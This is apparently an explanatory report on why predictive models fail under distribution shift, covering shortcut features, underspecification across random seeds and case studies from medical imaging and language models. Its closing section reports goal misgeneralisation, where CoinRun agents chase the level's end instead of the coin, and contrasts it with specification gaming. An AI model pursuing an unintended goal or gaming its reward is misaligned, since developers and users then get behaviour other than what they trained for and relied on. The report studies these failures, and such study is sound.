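# Why predictive models fail as the world changes: unstable correlations, distribution shift and monitoring

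## Stable and unstable patterns in training data

A predictive model is a rule that a computer works out from past examples and then applies to new cases. Hospitals use such models to estimate which patients are in danger, and banks use them to estimate which borrowers will repay. The examples come from a particular time and place, and the new cases usually come from another. The model stays accurate if the patterns in its examples persist. But accuracy can drop, sometimes badly, if a pattern held only while the data was being collected, even though the model passed every ordinary test before release. Researchers call the difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on distribution shift.

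### Training and the held-out test

Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, gives the example of a rule that predicts from a student's average homework grade, on a scale of 100, whether the student will pass the final exam. The training data are last year's students, with their averages and their exam results. The candidate rules are thresholds: predict a pass above 50, or above 51, and so on. For each threshold the computer counts how many of last year's students the rule gets wrong, and it keeps the threshold with the fewest errors. A finer model might take five separate assignment grades in place of one average, and a neural network might have millions of adjustable numbers in place of one threshold, but the principle carries over. Ordinary training (the textbooks call it empirical risk minimisation) looks for the rule with the lowest average error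 on the pooled examples. In symbols, with n examples that each pair an input Xᵢ with its answer Yᵢ, training looks for the rule h that minimises

L̂(h) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(h(Xᵢ), Yᵢ),

where the loss ℓ is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. Nothing in the formula refers to why an input goes with an answer. The homework average earns its place because it went with the exam result last year, and a student's shoe size would earn a place on the same terms.

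Error on the training examples makes the rule look more accurate than it is. Seldin's extreme case is a method that finds the past student with the most similar grades and copies that student's result. Each student in the training data is their own closest match, so the measured error is zero however badly the rule predicts for new students. Developers therefore set aside a random part of the examples, train on the rest, and measure the error on the part they set aside. This is the held-out test, and the accuracy it measures is called in-distribution accuracy. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls the split the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on.

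The examples come from a distribution P, which gives the probability of every possible combination of input and answer. If the held-out examples are independent draws from P, and nobody used them to choose the rule, then the held-out error is an unbiased estimate of the rule's error on further draws from P. Hoeffding's inequality, which *AutoSpec* (2024) sets out in full, shows that the probability of this estimate being off by ε or more is at most 2·exp(−2nε²), where n is the number of held-out examples. With 10,000 held-out examples, the chance that measured accuracy is two or more percentage points from true accuracy is at most 2·exp(−8), or about 0.0007. The bound holds however the model arrives at its answers.

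A held-out test is also reliable only under two conditions, and developers can break both. First, the test data must play no part in choosing the model. Seldin warns that a developer who tries method after method and keeps the one with the best test score no longer has an unbiased test, even if the data are still called a test set. The second condition matters more here: new cases must come from P, the same distribution as the test data. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) includes the single-distribution assumption in its theorem, with the training set and the held-out set both drawn from the same distribution. An introductory Princeton course text explains that, as a result, a model's predictions are valid only for data points from the distribution it was fitted on.

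If next year's students draft their homework with a chatbot, and their homework averages rise but their exam results do not, the old threshold will predict a pass for students who will fail. The held-out score correctly measured the model's performance on last year's students, and a million more records from last year would only have made it more precise. When data are dated, as product reviews are, Seldin suggests training on the earlier part and validating on the later part. This gives some idea of how much things vary over time, but it can only detect changes that have already happened.

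### Clever Hans

The standard illustration of this gap is a horse named Hans. Wilhelm von Osten, a retired mathematics teacher in Berlin, spent years teaching him to answer questions by tapping a forefoot. Hans appeared to add fractions, read German, tell the time and know the calendar. In September 1904 a commission found no sign of tricks. It did not conclude that Hans could think, though many newspaper readers believed it had. That autumn the psychologist Oskar Pfungst ran the experiments that settled the question. *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911) reports them trial by trial.

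Pfungst alternated trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which nobody present did. Hans correctly tapped out the number on a card in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner could see the card and in 8% of 49 trials when nobody could. For sums, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst another, so that only Hans could know the total. Hans got 3 of 31 right. When the two men repeated each sum knowing the total, he got 29 of 31. Tests with large blinders showed that Hans relied on sight. He was right in 89% of 56 trials when he could see the questioner and in 2 of 35 when he could not.

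The signal was a movement so small that von Osten never knew he made it. After asking a question, people bent forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the expected number, their heads jerked up a little, and he stopped. Once Pfungst had found the movement, he could make Hans give any answer he liked. He asked for 3 plus 4, stayed bent until the fourteenth tap, and got 14. The effect faded with distance, and beyond four and a half metres Hans gave no right answers.

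Every exhibition before that autumn had worked like a held-out test. The questions were new, and often the questioner was too, but the questioner always knew the answer and stood in plain view. Another thousand exhibitions would have produced the same high score, because under those conditions a horse that could do sums would behave the same as one that picked up visual cues from the questioner. Only tests with blinders and with numbers hidden from the questioner could distinguish the two.

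Machine learning adopted the name for this reason. According to *Deep learning evaluation using deep linguistic processing* (2017), Sturm compared the evaluation of learning systems to the story of Hans in 2014. The example now repeated most is from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), by Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues. They studied two image classifiers, an older statistical type and a neural network, that both had excellent scores on a public collection of 9,963 photographs. Using a method that marks which pixels contributed to a decision, they found that the neural network relied on the horse and rider, while the older classifier relied mostly on the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a photographer's source tag that nobody had noticed. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures sharply weakened the older classifier's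 decision and left the neural network's almost unchanged. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

The test pictures came from the same collection as the training pictures and had the same tags, so the test score could not reveal the problem. The neural network had a similar flaw, since it recognised aeroplanes partly by the plain blue strips that software had added to make the pictures square. Underspecification means that several quite different models can pass one held-out test equally well.

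### Environments, shift and features

An *environment* is one source of data with its own conditions, such as a hospital, a country or a year. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) describes a standard benchmark of tissue slides in which the training images come from three hospitals and the test images from a fourth. Hospitals stain and collect their slides slightly differently, and a model can pick up on the staining.

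Knowing which environment each example came from makes it possible to find failures that overall accuracy doesn't reveal. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) imitated the early months of the pandemic by merging 2,597 older chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, none of them showing COVID-19, with 535 from a public collection on GitHub that included COVID-19 cases. They trained a classifier on top of a large model that others had already trained on medical images. Accuracy on the test set, with sick and healthy cases weighted equally, was 88.6%. The classifier got all the older scans right, but its accuracy on the GitHub scans was 75.2%, and it raised a false alarm on 40% of those without the disease. Kauffmann and colleagues traced these errors to the large model, which treated scans as similar because they had similar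 writing on them.

*Distribution shift* occurs when the data distribution at some later time or place, Q, differs from the training distribution, P. For example, the first summer of extreme heat is a shift for an ice-cream sales forecast fitted to five ordinary summers. The change may be in the mix of inputs (covariate shift), the frequency of the outcomes (label shift), or the right answer for the same input (concept shift).

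A feature is any property of the input that a model can use. A *stable feature* has the same relation to the answer across environments, while an *unstable feature* predicts the answer in the training data through a relation that can change. In a collection of farm photographs, the shape of a cow and the green of the pasture both predict the label "cow". On a beach, the shape still predicts the label, but the pasture is gone, so a model that relied on the pasture misses the cow. Formally, a feature f is stable over a set of environments if the probability of each answer given f is the same in every one of them. The farm photographs alone are not enough to determine which feature is stable, because both predict the label there. Similarly, a feature that is stable across four hospitals may still fail in a fifth.

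Papers use several names for unstable features. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) contrasts "core" or "invariant" features with "spurious" ones. A model that relies on a spurious feature has taken a "shortcut". "Spurious" suggests a fluke, which is often wrong. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) separates correlations that exist in the world from those that data collection creates. Its running example is a model that sorts pictures of birds into landbirds and waterbirds. Waterbirds really do appear on water more often, so a watery background is decent evidence. If only the waterbird pictures carried a photographer's signature, that correlation would come from who took the pictures and would disappear with a different photographer.

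### Two meanings of "right for the right reasons"

People say that Hans and the classifier that relied on the source tag were right for the wrong reasons. It is less clear what the right reasons would be, because "the right reasons" covers two different requirements.

On one reading, a model is right for the right reasons when it uses the evidence that a competent person would use. Steinmann and colleagues define a correlation as spurious when it links the answer to a feature that is not relevant to solving the task as intended. Whether a correlation is spurious therefore depends on what people want the model to do. If the aim were to sort the pictures by habitat, the water would be the relevant feature and the bird's appearance would be the spurious one. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) likewise describes "valid" features as "intended or expected" ones.

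On the other reading, the model only has to use relationships that do not change. *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a family of training methods that try to identify features whose predictive relationships remain stable across environments. These features need not be ones that people use. A speck on a scan that no radiologist has ever looked at would qualify if it had the same relationship to the diagnosis in every hospital.

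With Hans, both readings give the same verdict, because watching heads is not how anyone does arithmetic and the head movement disappears when the questioner does not know the answer. They can also disagree. *Feature salience* (2026) discusses a sign that predicts an outcome only because a third factor causes both. Many people would call such a non-causal sign spurious, but if both causal links rest on lasting biology, the prediction should carry over to new populations. For example, age turns hair grey and also wears out the heart, so grey hair predicts heart disease without causing it. A model that relied on grey hair would probably still work in another city, unless hair dye became common there.

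Causal relations can also change. Penicillin once cured gonorrhoea reliably, and a model that predicted recovery from the prescription would have used the same evidence as a doctor. The model would have failed once resistant strains spread, even though the drug's effect had been causal.

Van der Linden's *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* describes work by Caruana and colleagues (2015) on a model that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die. The model rated patients with asthma as low risk. In the records they had indeed died less often, because doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia dangerous and sent those patients straight to intensive care. Asthma led to intensive care, which improved survival, so the relation was causal at every step, but it depended on hospital practice. If the hospital had used the model to decide whom to send home, it would have withdrawn the care that kept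 these patients' death rate low. Checking which features the model used would not have revealed the problem, because asthma is medically relevant. The problem was visible only in the direction of the effect, since the model treated asthma as lowering the risk of death.

Whether a model will keep working when the world changes depends on the stability of the patterns it uses. A competent person's judgement is useful evidence of stability, since doctors and birdwatchers have usually tried their signs in many places, but it is not proof. *Feature salience* points out that tools for inspecting models, like the one Lapuschkin and colleagues used, are not intended to detect distribution shift, so the user has to work out separately whether the relation behind a feature will hold from training into use. Whether people would accept a feature as evidence also matters for reasons other than stability.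 For example, a patient whom a hospital turned away because of hair colour would have a fair complaint even if the prediction was accurate.

The rest of this report covers why ordinary training so easily leads models to rely on unstable features, how changes in the world turn that reliance into errors, and how quickly accuracy falls. It also covers how much training methods, stress tests and monitoring can help, and whether a model that relies only on stable features predicts better once the data have changed.

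## Why training favours unstable features

Ordinary training reduces the average error on the pooled examples, and an unstable feature often reduces it more than a stable one does. The harm comes later, and its size depends on how much the unstable feature's relation to the answer changes.

### A worked example

Suppose a model has to sort blurry photographs into cows and camels, with equal numbers of each. The animal's outline matches the correct label in 80% of photographs, in every country and every year, so it is a stable feature. The background, grass for cows and sand for camels, matches the correct label in 95% of the training photographs, but that figure depends on where the photographers went. Suppose also that the errors of the two features are independent given the label, so cows on sand have misleading outlines as often as cows on grass.

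The weight a feature should get in a prediction is its log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of how often it is right to how often it is wrong. For the outline this is ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39, and for the background it is ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. Because the errors are independent, the best predictor adds the two log-odds when the features agree and subtracts the smaller from the larger when they conflict. A cow-like outline on grass gives 4.33 in favour of "cow", a probability of 98.7%. A cow-like outline on sand gives about 1.6 in favour of "camel", a probability of 83%.

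The background therefore wins every conflict. The best predictor gives the same answer as the background on every photograph and scores 95%, and the outline affects only its confidence. No rule that uses these two features can do better on the training distribution. Now keep the trained model as it is and let the background's agreement with the label fall:

| Background agrees with label | Trained model's accuracy | Accuracy using the outline alone | Trained model's accuracy when the features conflict |
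|---|---|---|---|
| 95% (training) | 95% | 80% | 83% |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% | 80% | 27% |
| 50% | 50% | 80% | 20% |

The outline becomes the better predictor when the background matches the label less than 80% of the time. At 50%, the background carries no information and the model does no better than guessing, although using the outline would give 80% accuracy. The model's confidence does not fall with its accuracy. On photographs where the two features conflict, it still assigns its answer a probability of 83% but is right only one time in five.

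Relying on the background can still be a reasonable choice. If a third of the photographs in use come from places where the background is useless and the rest look like the training data, the two rules are each right 80% of the time. Knowing which source each photograph came from might help, although more photographs from the same sources would not. If the background agreed with the label 99% of the time in one country and 91% in another, the gap would be a sign that the correlation may be unstable. Ordinary training hides this gap because it pools the two countries, giving an overall agreement of 95%. Methods such as invariant risk minimisation, covered in a later section, are designed to use it.

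### Geometric skew

In the example, the outline alone doesn't determine the label, so a model that maximises accuracy has to use the background. But models also rely on backgrounds when the animal's shape is enough to determine the label. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) tried to explain this harder case in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*. They considered only tasks where the stable feature always gives the right label and has the same distribution everywhere, and where the unstable feature takes only two values and is independent of the stable one given the label.

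The theory concerns linear classifiers. In the simplest version, the score of a photograph is a·x + b·u, where x measures the animal's shape (positive for cows, negative for camels) and u is +1 for grass and −1 for sand. A positive score means "cow". The max-margin classifier is the one with the smallest weights that still scores every training photograph of a cow at least 1 and every one of a camel at most −1. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, approaches this classifier on data like these if it runs long enough.

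If every cow has x = 1 and every camel has x = −1, the max-margin classifier ignores the background. A weight of a = 1 on x and b = 0 on the background is enough to classify every animal with a margin of 1. Any positive b lowers the score of cows on sand to a − b, so a would have to rise to keep that margin, making both weights larger. This holds even if 99% of the cows stand on grass, so it is puzzling that real classifiers use backgrounds at all.

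Hard examples explain why training favours unstable features. Nagarajan and colleagues fitted max-margin classifiers to growing numbers of handwritten digits, using only stable features, and found that the weights had to grow with the number of examples. They did not prove why, but they suspect that larger samples contain more rare, difficult cases. For example, if a dataset has many cows on grass and few on sand, the oddest-looking cow on grass will usually be odder than the oddest on sand.

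Suppose the hardest cow on grass has x = 0.2 and the hardest cow on sand has x = 1, with camels as the mirror image. A classifier that uses shape alone needs a = 5 to give the hardest cow a score of 1. A classifier that uses both features needs 0.2a + b ≥ 1 for the cows on grass and a − b ≥ 1 for the cows on sand, and a = 1.67 with b = 0.67 satisfies both. These weights are much smaller, so the max-margin classifier uses the background. Both classifiers label every training photograph correctly, but if the hardest cow on grass is photographed on sand, the max-margin classifier gives it a score of 0.33 − 0.67 = −0.33 and labels it a camel.

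Nagarajan and colleagues call this imbalance a geometric skew, and their first theorem bounds its effect. Let r be the size of the weights needed to fit the minority group (cows on sand, camels on grass) with stable features alone, divided by the size needed to fit everyone. Then

1 − 2√r ≤ b ≤ 1/r − 1.

In the example, r is 1/5, and 0.67 lies between the bounds of 0.11 and 4. As the unstable correlation strengthens, the minority group shrinks, r approaches 0 and b rises to about 1 or more. Swapping the background then changes a score by 2b, which is enough to misclassify an example with a score of 1. As the correlation vanishes, r approaches 1 and b approaches 0.

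The same argument helps to explain errors in neural networks, though the theorem does not cover them. Nagarajan and colleagues trained a ResNet, a standard image network, on small photographs to which they had added a line whose colour matched the class. Its accuracy fell by 10% or more when the colour no longer matched. In another test, most of the training pictures of cats and dogs had a blue tint and a few had a green one, with no link between tint and animal. Accuracy still fell by 20% or more on pictures that were all tinted green. Nagarajan and colleagues traced this drop to a correlation between the label and the difference between two colour channels, which nobody would have noticed by looking.

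### Statistical skew

Gradient descent has to stop at some point, and stopping it early creates a separate problem. In the easy photographs with x = ±1, the max-margin classifier ignores the background. Suppose 95% of the animals stand on their usual ground. Training starts with both weights at zero, so every photograph has the same loss, and the first step moves each weight in proportion to the average match between its feature and the label. This match is 1 for shape and 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 for the background. After one step, the background's weight is therefore 90% of the shape's, although the classifier does not need the background.

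Later steps should undo this, but they become tiny. With the exponential loss that Nagarajan and colleagues analysed, a photograph's influence on training shrinks exponentially as its score improves. Solving the equations for this two-weight case shows that b settles near ½·ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is how often the background agrees with the label, while a keeps growing like ln t, where t is the training time. With p at 95%, b settles near 1.47. The background matters less only because a grows, and the ratio b/a falls roughly as 1/ln t. Halving the ratio means squaring the training time, for example from a thousand steps to a million.

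Their second theorem extends this to all their easy tasks without geometric skew. The upper bound on the background's share is proportional to ln(p/(1 − p))/ln t. The numerator is the log-odds from the worked example, which are 2.94 at 95% agreement and 0 at 50%.

To isolate this statistical skew in neural networks, they made two copies of each image and added an unstable feature that agreed with the label in one copy and disagreed in the other. They then duplicated the agreeing copies until these outnumbered the disagreeing ones ten to one. Duplication doesn't change the geometry of the data, so any difference between the trained networks had to come from the proportions. Networks trained on the ten-to-one data relied more on the unstable feature than those trained on the balanced data, for both digits and photographs.

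For linear classifiers on these easy tasks, an unstable feature has little influence once both skews are gone. Nagarajan and colleagues expect other kinds of failure in harder tasks and deeper networks, and doubt that one remedy will fix them all.

### The bias towards simple features

Neural networks also tend to fit simple patterns before complex ones, which is known as simplicity bias. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment by Shah and colleagues. Each image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph. Class 1 always paired a 0 with a car, and class 2 a 1 with a truck, so either half was enough for a perfect score. Every network they trained used only the digit, and replacing the photograph did not change its answers. Larger networks and combinations of networks behaved the same way. The 2026 paper finds, however, that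 the strongest components of such networks do respond to the photograph, so a network can represent a feature without using it in its answers.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain the tendency by treating learning as compression. On this view, a model favours the rule that minimises the total number of bits needed to describe the rule and correct its errors on the training data. For example, a shortcut that takes 100 bits to describe and is right 95% of the time needs about 0.29 bits of correction per example. A complex rule that takes 10,000 bits to describe and is always right gives a smaller total only once there are more than roughly 35,000 examples. Marty and colleagues predicted such switches from simple to complex features as data grow, and they observed them in networks trained on a partly synthetic benchmark. In the data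 of Shah and colleagues the digit is never wrong, so on this account no amount of such data would make a model switch to the photograph.

Simple features are not always unstable. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) reviews work that credits the bias towards simple features for much of neural networks' success on new data. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) describes an experiment that added an unstable pixel to images of digits. When the pixel was faint, standard gradient descent concentrated on the digit and did better than Muon, a newer training algorithm that learns features more evenly. When the pixel was bright, it dominated, and Muon did better. Steinmann and colleagues note that models also tend towards shortcuts when the relevant features are noisier, and that very large models can memorise the few training examples that contradict the shortcut,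 which removes the pressure to learn anything else.

### How people plant unstable features

Researchers add the unstable feature on purpose in experiments, but in ordinary data people add it in the course of their work, often because they already know or suspect the answer.

Doctors sometimes mark a suspicious mole with violet surgical ink before removing it. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested how this ink affects a neural network trained on more than 120,000 skin images and approved as a medical device in Europe. It compared photographs of the same 130 moles, 107 benign and 23 melanomas, with and without ink. The network raised false alarms on 17 of the benign moles without ink and 58 with it, so its specificity, the share of benign moles it correctly cleared, fell from 84.1% to 45.8%. Cropping the marked images to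 show only the mole reduced the false alarms to 3.

The moles were the same, so the ink must have caused the rise in false alarms. The study's explanation is that ink was probably more common in the melanoma images used to train the network. The network also did better on cropped images than on the original unmarked ones, which suggests that other things around the mole had been misleading it too.

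The COVID-19 X-ray models are a more extreme case, because the misleading cue was the hospital a scan came from rather than ink. Many early models learned from the kind of merged collection that Kauffmann and colleagues imitated, with sick patients' scans from one source and healthy patients' scans from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a model using 408 scans from a public GitHub collection, mostly figures from scientific papers, and 112,120 older scans from a single US hospital. They also built a second dataset from one region of Spain, which they expected to be cleaner.

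The researchers scored the models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random infected patient above a random uninfected one. Guessing scores 0.5. Both models scored above 0.99 on held-out scans from their own dataset but between 0.70 and 0.76 on scans from the other dataset, so they lost about half of their advantage over guessing. Simpler models had the same gap. The gap also remained when the researchers counted Spanish patients as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease, so a difference in what the label meant is unlikely to be the cause.

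Editing the images showed which features the models had used. X-rays carry small letters that mark the patient's left or right side, and hospitals print them in different styles. DeGrave and colleagues swapped these letters between a positive and a negative scan. The predicted log-odds of COVID-19 for the negative scan rose from −13.86 to −0.01, or from about one in a million to an even chance. Swapping random patches of the same size had much smaller effects. Moving a healthy patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to appear in the positive scans, also raised the predicted odds.

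Some of these shortcuts work in several hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could detect a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both datasets, so a model could pass a test at a new hospital partly by relying on these features. They concluded that signs of disease accounted for only a minority of their models' performance.

An earlier pneumonia study, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, measured how well a patient's hospital system alone predicts the disease. A network trained on scans from two hospital systems scored an AUC of 0.931 on held-out scans from the same two systems and 0.815 at a third. Ranking patients only by their hospital system's average pneumonia rate scored 0.861 on the two-system test.

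Better data collection can avoid some of this. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found differences in sharpness and contrast between sick and healthy scans in COVIDx, a popular public collection assembled by computer scientists, but none in three collections curated by medical professionals. *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (2022) describes a model with an AUC of 0.82 on later scans from its own hospital system and 0.79 to 0.82 on three outside collections. These scores are far below 0.99, and at its fixed threshold the model detected only about half of the infected patients, but it performed about as well on the outside scans as on those from its own system. Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports DeGrave and Janizek's advice that every hospital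 in a study should supply both positive and negative scans.

### Which feature wins in a language model

Language models pick up unstable features when developers train them further for a particular purpose, often using people's choices between pairs of answers. Theorems and experiments in *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* (Thornley, Semendinger and Moya, 2026) suggest that training on such choices rewards every feature that correlates with the better answer. This happens even with unlimited, correctly labelled data, just as the 2.94 in the worked example stays the same however many photographs there are. The damage varies by task. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, models often, but not always, performed worse when the training data had 90% spurious correlation rather than 10%.

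A recent series of experiments tested which feature a model learns when two features each predict the label perfectly. The researchers fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, to separate code with Spanish wording from English prose, then tested it on Spanish prose and English code. The classifier sorted the test examples by language, although the researchers had wanted it to distinguish code from prose.

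They repeated this with 37 features, including capital letters, emotional tone and lying, in 663 pairs. Most of the results fitted a simple scheme, much like chess ratings, in which each feature has one number for its strength and the difference between two strengths predicts how firmly the classifier follows the stronger feature. When the researchers used the other pairs to predict which feature the classifier would follow in a given pair, they were right 92.4% of the time for fine-tuned models and 96.5% of the time for probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations.

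Features that run through a whole passage, such as its language or a habit of replacing letters with digits, were among the strongest. Lying, sycophancy and harmful advice were among the weakest. In one test, a classifier trained on emotional false texts and flat truthful ones judged an emotionless passage by its tone, even though every sentence in it was false. For probes, a feature's strength depended mostly on how far it shifted the model's average activations, much as the bright pixel dominated the digit. Fine-tuned models followed that pattern less closely. Naming the intended feature in the prompt usually moved them towards it but had little effect on the probes.

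When a third combination was added to the training data, such as English code with the label "code", the classifier gave the right answer on the missing fourth combination in 69% of pairs. This usually failed when the unwanted feature was much stronger. When two features were almost equally strong, about 40% of the fine-tuning runs produced a classifier that gave the same answer to nearly every text, and rerunning the training on the same data sometimes changed which feature the classifier used. An AI agent wrote and ran most of the code for these experiments, and the researchers put the chance that their overall account is correct at about 80%.

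## Why equally accurate models behave differently in use

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues argued in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) that a common reason models fail in use is that repeated training runs on the same data can produce models that behave differently. They traced this to underspecification, meaning that nothing in the training procedure favours one of the models that pass the held-out test over another, so incidental choices determine which one the developer gets. The simplest example is the random seed, a number that sets a network's starting weights and the order of its training examples.

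A different kind of failure occurs when a model has to use an unstable feature to get the best score on its data. In the worked example with cows and camels, every well-trained model would use the background and fail on cows on sand. D'Amour and colleagues classify the surgical ink example this way, because a doctor who marks a mole may know things that the photograph does not show. With underspecification, a model that ignores the unstable feature would score just as well, but training may or may not produce that model.

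Retraining with a new seed can help show whether the data or an underspecified training procedure is at fault. If the problem is the data, models whose training is identical except for the seed should all fail in the same way, whereas an underspecified procedure should produce models that perform equally well on the held-out test but differ on other data.

### An epidemic with two possible peaks

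The simplest example in the study has only two adjustable numbers. A standard model of an epidemic divides a population of N people into the susceptible (S), the infected (I) and the recovered. If b is the transmission rate and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious, then

dS/dt = −b·S·I/N and dI/dt = b·S·I/N − I/D.

In the first weeks almost everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and the second equation becomes dI/dt = (b − 1/D)·I. Infections grow exponentially at the rate b − 1/D. We can estimate this rate from early case counts, but not b or D separately.

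Take b = 0.3 with D = 10, and b = 0.7 with D = 2. Both pairs give a growth rate of 0.2 a day, which doubles infections every three and a half days. In a city of a million people that starts with 10 infections, both predict about 540 on day 20. The peak depends on R = bD, the number of people that one infected person infects while everyone is susceptible. Infections stop rising when S/N has fallen to 1/R, and solving the equations up to that point gives a peak share of

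1 − (1 + ln R)/R.

For the first pair, R is 3 and about 30% of the population is infected at the peak. For the second, R is 1.4 and the peak is about 4.5%. Either 300,000 or 45,000 people in the city would be infected at once, and a forecaster with 20 days of case counts could not tell which.

D'Amour and colleagues simulated an epidemic from these same equations, so their model had exactly the right form. They then fitted b and D to the early infections by gradient descent. Fits that started from different values of D matched the early data equally well but predicted peaks that differed by orders of magnitude. Epidemiologists narrow the possible values of D with other evidence, such as how long patients carry the virus.

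### Copies that differ only in their seed

The researchers then trained 50 copies of a much larger model, the image network ResNet-50, on labelled photographs from ImageNet, changing only the random seed. Held-out accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same test pictures, accuracy averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst copies would be about 11 points apart on the pixelated pictures and about half a point apart on the ordinary ones. A copy's held-out score did not reliably predict its score on the altered pictures.

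The copies' accuracy varied less on other tests, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points on brightened pictures and 0.2 on ObjectNet, a collection that shows everyday objects in varied settings and positions. The seed explains only a small part of the lost accuracy. The average copy lost 56 points to pixelation, and a loss common to all the copies must come from something they share, such as the training photographs or the network's design. However, D'Amour and colleagues point out that changing only the seed understates the problem, because developers make many other arbitrary choices, such as the batch size and the learning rate.

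Underspecification also occurs in simple linear models. People tend to inherit neighbouring genetic variants together, so within one population several variants can predict a trait almost equally well even if only one affects it. In one study, researchers built 1,000 linear scores that predict pressure inside the eye, each using a different choice of variants from these groups. They fitted the scores to data from mostly British participants in the UK Biobank, a large health database. The scores had similar errors on held-out British participants but varied far more on non-British ones. The rank correlation between the scores' results in the two populations was 0.135, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The standard method of choosing variants did slightly better than random choice on British participants and no better on non-British ones.

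Researchers trained five copies of the language model BERT from scratch, then fine-tuned each one 20 times to identify whom a pronoun refers to. The 100 resulting models all scored between 96.0% and 96.5% on the held-out test, but they differed in how much they relied on links between gender and jobs. The correlation between a model's gender bias for each occupation and the real share of women in it ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier work had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 across different types of model, so changing the random seed made about as much difference as changing the type. Accuracy had almost no relation to reliance on gender (a rank correlation of 0.08), which suggests that the task does not require using gender.

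Ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease varied more in performance on images from a camera type missing from the training data than on the held-out test. Only 287 images came from that camera type, but the small sample would not easily explain the extra variation.

### Speech and language models since 2025

The effect can be larger in newer systems. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, fine-tuned a speech recognition model six times on 460 hours of audiobook recordings. Every run started from the same weights, so changing the random seed mainly changed the order of the training examples. The six models' word error rates were within 0.04 percentage points of each other on held-out audiobooks, but up to 8.57 points apart on Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers. The model that did best on the held-out audiobooks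 did worst on Common Voice. Across three runs of a model four times as large, the spreads were 0.06 points on audiobooks and 2.66 points on Common Voice.

Ginjala and colleagues also measured the gaps in error rate between groups of speakers. These gaps varied more from seed to seed when the training data grew from 100 to 460 hours of similar clean recordings. The seed mattered less with 960 hours of more varied recordings, but it still had an effect.

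Large changes can also occur within a single training run. Wen, Wu and colleagues tested copies of the language model OLMo3-32B saved during training (*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, 2026). In one test, the model is given a series of sums whose answers happen to run 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by a sum whose answer breaks the sequence. The model got 81% of these final sums right after training on 2.17 trillion tokens (pieces of text), none at 2.19 trillion and 81.7% at 2.21 trillion. Its scores on ten common datasets stayed stable throughout training.

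Other studies found more consistency. *PolyPythias*, which compares 50 training runs of small language models, found that training was largely similar across seeds, with some outlier runs. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that larger models trained from different seeds become more alike late in training, while smaller ones do not. But the study averaged agreement across tokens, and the models agreed less reliably on rare words than on common ones.

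### Agents that learn the wrong goal

The same ambiguity affects agents, which choose actions instead of labels. Developers often train them by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts towards those that earn a reward. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple video game for such agents. The character starts at the far left of a level, avoids obstacles and earns the only reward by collecting a coin at the far right.

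Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on game levels where heading for the coin and heading for the right-hand end always earned the same reward. When the coin was then put in random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles, but they ran to the end and often missed the coin. When they did collect it, it was mostly by luck. In the follow-up study *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%, a gap that may only reflect the standard agent's skill at avoiding hazards.

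In this failure, called *goal misgeneralisation*, the agent keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue a goal its developers did not intend. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes it from specification gaming, in which the designers reward the wrong thing. In CoinRun the reward was correct on every training level, but no level separated the two goals. "Goal" here describes behaviour and does not imply that the agent has desires.

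Shah and colleagues found a similar failure in a language model without reinforcement learning. They gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten example dialogues in which a computer evaluated expressions such as x + y − 3. Each expression had exactly two unknowns, and the computer prompted the user for their values before answering. When the researchers then gave Gopher 6 + 2, it generated the question "What's 6?" before giving the answer.

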